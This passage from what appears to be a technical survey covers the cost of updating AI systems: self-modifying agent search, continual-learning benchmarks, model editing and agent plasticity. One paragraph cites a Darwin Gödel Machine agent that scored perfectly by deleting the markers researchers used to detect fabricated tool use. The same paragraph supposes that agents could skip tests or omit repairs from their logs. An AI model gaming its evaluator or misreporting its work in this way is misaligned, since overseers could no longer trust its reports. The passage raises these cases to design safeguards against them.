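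The estimate is an average, whereas true CMP depends on the best descendant. HGM narrows this gap by testing promising agents more often, so they carry more weight in the average. To choose which agent to modify, HGM draws a random value for each clade from the range that is plausible given its test results, then picks the agent whose clade has the highest value. A clade with few tests has a wide range of plausible values, so its agent is still chosen occasionally. HGM adds a new agent only when the number of tests to the power 0.6 is at least the number of agents, which allows about 55 agents for 800 tests. SICA, by contrast, tests every new agent on the full set of tasks.

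### The theorem and its assumptions

Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 connects CMP with the Gödel Machine. It assumes that

- only the final agent's performance counts,
- tests are repeatable, so earlier events don't affect a result,
- searching for proofs uses none of the budget, and
- every self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

Under these assumptions, knowing the true CMP is enough to make the same decisions as a Gödel Machine. At each step, the machine chooses between keeping the parent and accepting the child. True CMP equals the expected final result of each choice, so picking the option with the higher CMP is optimal.

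The theorem does not cover the estimated CMP that HGM uses. The first assumption also excludes a household robot, which has to be useful while it learns. The repeatability assumption is reasonable for programming tasks, which researchers can reset, but not for a household, where people remember the robot's earlier mistakes, such as breaking a cup.

### How well the estimate predicts improvement

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues used the finished family trees to check how closely each method's selection measure correlated with the best score an agent's descendants later reached. For HGM, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant, since these would have revealed the answer. For SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), another self-modifying agent, they used the agent's own test score. In the weighted correlations, agents with more tests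 count for more.

| Method | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| DGM | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| HGM | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

Both benchmarks consist of programming tasks. HGM's estimate was the best predictor in every comparison, with weighted correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the other predictors. But its unweighted advantage on SWE-Verified-60 is small, at 0.51 against 0.44. The estimate is most useful for agents that already have descendants, because for a new agent it is the same as the agent's own score.

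HGM also found better agents and used far less computer time. All three methods started from the same agent, which solved 40% of the SWE-Verified-60 tasks and 20.3% of the Polyglot tasks. Each method was limited to 800 tests per benchmark.

| Method | SWE-Verified-60 accuracy | CPU-hours | Polyglot accuracy | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
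| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM's lead over DGM is only two tasks out of 60. Its time savings are much larger, but CMP may not account for most of them, because HGM also runs tests and modifications in parallel and can stop testing a weak agent early. In a longer search with 8,000 tests, HGM raised an agent's accuracy on the full 500-task benchmark from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, so its gains extended beyond the tests used in the search.

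*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in a search for better ways to train language models. The system tested 64 training algorithms and selected three at a time as parents for new ones. In 11 of 21 comparable rounds, the highest-scoring parent did not lead to the best eventual descendant. In one round, the parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest-scoring parent led to the best algorithm of the whole search, which scored 52.5, while the best descendant of the highest-scoring parent scored 48.4.

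The top scorer won 10 of 21 rounds. It would have won about 7 by chance if a parent's score carried no information about its descendants, so the score was at best a weak predictor of them. But the evidence is retrospective, and the rounds weren't independent because they belonged to the same family tree.

### Why one improvement does not guarantee another

Testing an agent more thoroughly before accepting it would not solve this problem. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a first improvement can pass every check and still guarantee nothing about later ones. The proof uses four equally common tasks. The initial agent solves only the fourth, and its first modification lets it also solve the first, raising its success rate from 25% to 50%.

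In one version of what happens next, the second modification lets the agent solve another task and reach 75%. In the other, no later modification changes its performance. Up to that point, both versions have the same language model, possible modifications and test results, so no test of the first step could tell them apart.

The proof allows a change in the code to affect behaviour in any way. Real programs have more structure, so an engineer who reads the code may be able to foresee some dead ends. Cai and colleagues also prove that if every update passes their statistical check and the mix of tasks stays the same, the guaranteed gains add up with high probability. Checking each update can therefore protect the progress an agent has made, even though it can't predict further progress.

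### Why good descendants are only indirect evidence

CMP measures how good an agent's descendants can become, but not how much computation it takes to produce them. Theorem 1 assumes that every modification uses one unit of the budget, which rules out differences in computation between modifications. Suppose agent A reaches 55% after five modifications of 100 GPU-hours each, and agent B reaches 54% after five modifications of 10 GPU-hours each. CMP ranks A higher, although its descendants took ten times as much computation.

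A designer could correct for this by subtracting a penalty for the compute used by all the modifications along the way. With a penalty of 0.01 percentage points per GPU-hour, A's value would fall to 50 and B's to 53.5. Xia and colleagues' system goes partway toward this. One part of its selection rule measures how much the best descendants improve on the parent, rather than their scores, and gives less credit to improvements that take more generations.

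A clade may also succeed for reasons other than having code that is easy to change. A self-modifying agent writes its own changes, so a skilled one may succeed even if its code is badly organised. By contrast, the same outside language model proposed every change in Xia and colleagues' search, so differences between parents depended more on the algorithms. A larger clade also has more chances to succeed by luck. If each descendant has a 10% chance of a big improvement, at least one success is 88% likely among 20 descendants but only 41% likely among five.

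The modifications in these experiments also differ from many of the updates a deployed system needs. They are all meant to raise the score on a fixed set of tasks, whereas the household robot has to accept new facts, new preferences and requests to delete data. An agent whose descendants keep getting better at programming might still need full retraining to remove one hotel guest's records.

Adding update cost to the selection rule would give the search something new to exploit. Lo and Zhao show that when the evaluator has the wrong target, trying more variants only brings the agent to that target faster. They cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine in which an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect made-up tool use. An agent selected for low update cost could similarly skip its tests or leave repairs out of its log. A program that the agent can't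 edit should therefore record what each update consumed.

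## Testing whether updates became cheaper

Once a program records what each update consumed, a designer can test whether a design meant to make updates cheaper has done so. The test puts that design and several simpler ones through the same changes:

1. Write down a sequence of updates before building anything, and include kinds that nobody had in mind when planning the design.
2. Choose simpler designs as baselines, and give them the same data and the same amount of tuning.
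3. Set a target that the system must reach after every update, covering both the new behaviour and the old.
4. Record each design's up-front cost and its performance before any update.
5. Make the updates in order, without restoring the original system in between. After each one, record what it consumed and retest the whole system.
6. Plot each design's cumulative cost and see where the lines cross.
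7. Repeat the test with the updates in a different order.

### Choosing the updates

A designer who writes the whole sequence of changes will tend to include ones that suit the design. The log of a system already in use is a better source, and a colleague who hasn't seen the design can suggest more changes. For the household robot, the colleague might suggest that the family adopts a dog or starts speaking Portuguese. Neither change fits neatly into the map, the list of preferences or the table of facts.

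Some systems produce a suitable stream of updates in normal use. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes a model that predicts how fast training jobs will run on different hardware. A program retrains the model every night on the last 30 days of data, about 750,000 job attempts, holding out the most recent day for testing. Designers without such a stream can use public data in its natural order. One example is CLEAR, a collection of images from 2004 to 2014 that *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) divides into ten tasks, one per year. But public data can be a poor substitute. *InCLAD* (2026) presents a benchmark for factory inspection and acknowledges that existing public datasets only partly reflect how real production lines vary.

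Feuerriegel's study of 25 product configurations at Bosch also used a real stream, but it measured the cost of maintaining the machines. Better predictions can lower that cost even if updating the model takes more work than before. To measure the resources used by updates on the same stream, researchers would have to record the computation, stored sensor data and engineers' hours that each method needed to reach the same accuracy on each new configuration.

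The order of the updates can greatly change the result. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated planners for self-driving cars on seven groups of driving situations, one group at a time. One planner started with a driving score of 0.823 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its score fell to 0.318 after small adapters were trained on all seven groups, but only to 0.776 when the order was reversed. Repeating the first order with different random numbers gave 0.364, so chance in training explains little of the gap. A designer who tested only one order could therefore have found either a large loss or a modest one with the same method.

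### Choosing the baselines

At least three baselines are useful. Retraining from scratch shows whether keeping the old system saves anything, and the designer should also test retraining once for several updates together. Plain fine-tuning shows whether the special design is better than just continuing to train. A frozen model with retrieval shows whether the weights needed to change.

*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) compares updating a model with rebuilding it. AI agents had to work out the rules of a business system that changed three times. After each change, one agent revised its existing model of the rules, while another started again. The table gives the results for one of the three language models tested, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer.

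| | After the first change | After the second | After the third | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the old model | 94.4 | 94.3 | 79.9 | 89.5 |
| Start again | 93.4 | 70.5 | 90.2 | 84.7 |

For all three language models, revising was better on average than starting again, but starting again was better after the third change. The revised model still contained a rule that no longer applied and kept predicting its effects. A test that ended after two changes would not have shown this.

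A fourth baseline is the existing system without any update. In the main driving experiments, none of the update methods measurably improved on the original planner in simulated driving, so by that measure even an inexpensive update was not worth the money.

### Setting the target

The resources that different designs use for an update are comparable only if every design has to reach the same standard. For the robot, the target might be to answer 95% of test questions about the new fact correctly while getting wrong no more than 1% of the questions it previously answered correctly. If a design can't reach the target, testers should record a failure instead of the resources it used.

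The designer should count side effects against the system that was in service before the sequence began. A common measure in continual learning, backward transfer, uses a different starting point. It takes the score on each task at the end of the sequence and subtracts the score just after the system learned that task. Suppose the robot handles 80% of tidying jobs, drops to 70% during an update meant to improve tidying, and stays at 70%. Backward transfer is zero, but the owner has lost 10 points. For seven tasks, Li and colleagues write the relationship as

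final change = change just after learning each task + (6/7) × backward transfer,

where the first two terms are averages over all seven tasks, measured from the system in service. In 12 runs with one of their planners, most of the loss was already there just after learning, and backward transfer detected no clear change.

The test should also resemble real use. A quick way to test a driving planner is to compare its planned path with the one a human driver took. Six of the 12 runs improved on the original planner by that measure, but all 12 were worse than the original when the planner controlled a simulated car.

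A low rate of side effects means little by itself, because a system can avoid forgetting by not learning. In *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), one method for spotting defective products seemed to get better at earlier tasks as it learned new ones, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a safety filter for simulated robots. The filter removed 98% to 100% of rule violations on five of six tasks by discarding the robot's actions, but the robot completed none of the tasks.

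### Counting what the updates consume

The log should cover computation, data, labour, checking and repair. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) recommends recording such categories separately before adding them up, and warns that supervision can account for most of the total. The log should also include failed attempts. *From Acting to Learning* (2026) counts the time spent on loading the model, interrupted runs and shutting down.

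Checking can also add work by rejecting good updates. Qin and colleagues built a gate that compares each retrained robot skill with the version in use. It rejected all twelve faulty versions they introduced deliberately, but also 22.5% of sound ones. If every rejection means training again, with the same chance of rejection each time, an accepted update takes 1/0.775, or about 1.3, training runs on average.

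Researchers easily overlook the computation needed to tune a system up front. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) compares 90 configurations on a sequence of 100 tasks. Training all of them on every task would take 9,000 units of computation, where one unit trains one configuration on one task. Dropping weaker configurations along the way reduced this to 28.2%, or about 2,540 units, which is still 25 times the computation needed to run the chosen configuration once. Tuning on the test sequence also relies on information that wouldn't be available in use, as Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*. Designers should therefore tune on one sequence and test on another.

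Meinert and colleagues also note that an agent can appear stable by replaying all its past experience or keeping a separate model for every task, which moves the difficulty into storage, model size or computation. An update can also shift computation into everyday use. *ESCROW* (2026) describes a system that revises the written skills of office agents. When it learned from one case at a time, the system read 379,000 tokens in each round of revision, and the agent then read 402,000 tokens for every case it handled. Learning from 40 cases at a time cut the reading per round to 36,000 tokens but raised the agent's reading per case to 453,000. After seven cases, the agent's extra reading cancels out the saving from one round of revision.

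### A worked comparison

The table gives the cumulative GPU-hours used for 24 updates to the household robot. All the numbers are invented. The first 18 updates change facts and preferences, as the designer expected, and the last six teach chores that nobody foresaw. The row for update 0 shows the GPU-hours used before the first update.

| After update | Retraining each time | Plain fine-tuning | Frozen model with retrieval | Structured design |
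|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 57 | 22 | 124 |
| 12 | 240 | 150 | 34 | 148 |
| 18 | 360 | 279 | 46 | 172 |
| 24 | 480 | 444 | Misses the target | 328 |

Each retraining takes 20 GPU-hours. Fine-tuning takes 7 for the first update, and each later update takes one GPU-hour more than the previous one because there are more side effects to repair. The structured design takes 4 for an expected update. Including setup, its total GPU-hours fall below those of retraining at the seventh update and those of fine-tuning at the twelfth.

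These figures leave out the performance penalty. If the structured design performs slightly worse from the start, and that loss is equivalent to 2 GPU-hours between each update and the next, the design overtakes retraining at the eighth update and fine-tuning at the fourteenth. This is the same calculation as the break-even condition, but with measurements instead of forecasts.

The totals in the last row can be misleading on their own. The structured design has the lowest total of the three designs that reached every target, but each unforeseen chore took it 26 GPU-hours, more than a full retraining. If all later updates were unforeseen chores, the totals for retraining and the structured design would be equal after 26 more. A combination does better than any of the four designs. Using retrieval for the first 18 updates and retraining for each of the last six takes 46 + 120 = 166 GPU-hours,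 or 66 if the new chores can wait for a single retraining.

### Giving every method the same budget

Researchers often compare methods that use different amounts of computation. Prabhu and colleagues (2023) gave continual-learning methods equal computation on large streams of images, and none of the established methods they tested did better than training on a random sample of stored data. Elaborate methods often do extra computation at each training step, for example to protect old weights. A method that doubles the computation per step can take half as many steps with the same total, so the extra computation has to improve the model more than the lost steps would have.

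The driving study had a broadly similar result, although it matched training steps rather than computation. It compared replay, which mixes in up to 512 stored examples from each earlier group, with a more complicated method that removes the parts of a gradient likely to disturb earlier learning. Each method had the higher final driving score in three of the six comparisons. Replay processed 19% more examples, and the other method needed extra computation to determine which directions to protect, so neither had a clear advantage.

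Modules can also seem to work better because they had a larger budget. In an early comparison in the simulated-robot study, four skill modules seemed to outperform a single one, but they had ten times the budget. With equal budgets, the single module did far better. It was still at the goal position at the end of 73.4% of the attempts that reached it, compared with 2.3% for the four modules.

This doesn't show that modules in general are a bad idea, because these four were complete policies that took turns on a timer, and one could take over before another had finished. Restoring the missing rule about when to stop improved the result in every repetition. Repetitions matter because the best success rate of a single method ranged from 23.3% to 73.3% depending on the random seed.

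Tests of agents that learn without changing their weights need the same care. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) reports that a system for accumulating knowledge raised the pass rate of an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 by about half. The average cost per task also rose, from $0.19 to $0.80, so each solved task cost about 2.8 times as much. A fair comparison would also let the original agent spend $0.80 per task, perhaps on checking its work or trying again.

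### Why edits do better in tests than in use

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, collected questions that language models had answered wrongly, edited the models to correct the answers, and asked the questions again under ordinary conditions. On average, 38.5% of the edits to the first model they tested succeeded, compared with about 96% for the same kind of edit under the usual tests. The new questions were only slightly harder than those in older benchmarks. On one older benchmark, the average success rate fell from 95.6% to 43.8% when the researchers changed only the testing method.

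Most of the difference came from teacher forcing, a method in which the test program gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before it produces each new one. If the right answer is "Horacio Coppola" and the model starts with "Pablo", the program still supplies "Horacio" before asking for the second word, so the first mistake can't lead to another. Teacher forcing is a sensible way to train a model, but the correct words aren't available when an owner asks a real question.

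The usual tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model output that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. The tests count this as correct because they cut it off after "April 1st". Other models gave the right name and then repeated it or went on to something irrelevant. For the editing method ROME on a model with eight billion weights, letting the output continue until the model ended it lowered the success rate from 95.4% to 47.8%. Adding ordinary task instructions to the question helped the model to stop, but the rate still fell from 78.3% to 55.6%.

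### From one edit to a thousand

In these tests, the researchers restored the original model after each edit. When they instead made 1,000 edits in sequence, most methods failed almost completely. The table shows the results for a model with seven billion weights. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, MEMIT is a successor to ROME designed for many edits, and GRACE and WISE store edits in added parts of the model.

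| Method | One edit, usual test | One edit, realistic test | 1,000 edits, realistic test | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

Fine-tuning kept the most edits but lost nearly everything else, while GRACE preserved unrelated answers but learned almost nothing. A designer who looked at only one of the last two columns could choose either method, depending on the column.

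Small side effects that are hard to detect after a single edit can explain much of the collapse. Suppose each edit has a 0.5% chance of breaking any given earlier one. In a test of two edits, the first has a 99.5% chance of still being correct at the end. In a sequence of 1,000, the first edit is followed by 999 others, so its chance falls to 0.995⁹⁹⁹, or about 0.7%. Later edits have fewer edits after them that could break them, but on average only about 20% of the 1,000 are still correct at the end.

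The editing method can also get worse as the model becomes less like the one it was designed for. When Yang and colleagues made 100 edits with MEMIT in five batches, the first batch worked well at first but then deteriorated, and later batches worked less well from the start. MEMIT worked best when they made all 1,000 edits in one batch, but every method they tried in batches got less than 30% of 1,000 edits right.

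The study covers only methods that edit the model itself. It acknowledges that putting the new facts in the prompt may work better for answering questions, so the baselines should include a frozen model with retrieval.

### Agent plasticity

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve through experience and measures how much performance they gain for each dollar they spend on learning. The agent's language model stays frozen. The agent writes programs, instructions and notes for itself, and later copies of it start with these saved files and a blank conversation.

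In the main chess experiment, each agent had 20 rounds of learning. In every round it played 16 training games against the chess program Stockfish, studied them, and proposed changes to its files. An automatic check rejected changes that were malformed or wouldn't run. The researchers measured progress with 12 separate games at the same level and 12 against stronger opponents, and the agent never saw those results.

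The learning cost up to round T adds up the model calls for playing training games and for studying them:

C_T = Σ (training cost + study cost), over all rounds before T.

It includes rejected attempts. If an agent spends $6 on games, $1 on a change that fails the check and $1 on one that passes, the round costs $8. Plasticity is then

(S_T − S₀) / C_T,

where S₀ and S_T are the scores on the separate games at the start and after T rounds. This ratio falls if an agent continues to spend money after it has stopped improving. For their main results, the researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve to the scores and measured plasticity up to the point where the agent had made 90% of its estimated gain.

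| Agent's model | Points gained per $1,000, averaged over chess, Go and Hex |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 298 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 (no reliable gain) |

The agent that learned most cheaply was not the best player. In the harder version of chess, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five checkpoints, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from about zero to 36.9%. Fable 5 therefore meets a 35% target without any learning, while Sol falls short of a 60% target even after learning. Measuring plasticity is no substitute for measuring the cost of reaching a target score, because that cost also depends on the agent's starting score.

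The ranking also changed with the task. In NetHack, a long dungeon game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. In Go, Claude Opus 5 improved substantially until the last checkpoint, when a mistake in one of its own tools caused a sharp drop. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the whole learning curve.

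To find out why some agents didn't improve, the researchers checked whether they used their saved files. In chess, GPT-5.6 Luna failed to use its files in about 98% of the decisions where they were relevant. Four other agents, including the strongest learners, used theirs in 94% to 98% of such decisions. Most of these four agents' remaining mistakes occurred while they were using a relevant file, so better retrieval would help them less than it would help Luna. These findings are observational, and a file that is relevant to a move may still be of poor quality.

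Learning cost is narrower than update cost. It excludes human labour and the 24 separate games played at each checkpoint, although an owner would need some check like those games before trusting the new files. It also depends on the prices AI companies charge. The experiment has no control group that spent the same amount on studying without feedback from games, so it can't show how much of the gain came from experience and how much from extra computation.

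### Diagnosing a disappointing result

If a design fails the test, the pattern of costs over the sequence often suggests where to look.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Each edit is cheap, but side effects keep rising | Edits interfere in shared weights | Retest old edits after each new one, and retrain before the losses accumulate |
| Savings appear only on foreseen changes | The module boundaries follow a forecast that was too narrow | Compare the forecast with the log, and retrain for the other changes |
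| Similar updates take more training each time | The network is losing plasticity | Make the same update on an earlier checkpoint and compare |
| Computation falls, but the total cost doesn't | Checking or labour has become the largest cost | Record each category separately, and narrow what each update can affect |
| The system forgets nothing but learns little | The protection is too strong | Loosen it, and report new and old performance together |
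| Edits pass the tests but fail in conversation | The test supplies part of the answer or cuts off the output | Ask in new words and let the model finish |
| The best design changes with the order of updates | One update does most of the damage | Find that update and handle it separately |
| Updates are cheap, but each use costs more | The design has moved work into prompts or searches | Add the running cost up to the next update |
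| An agent saves useful tools but doesn't improve | It doesn't use them, or they fail in new situations | Check how often it uses them before asking for better ones |
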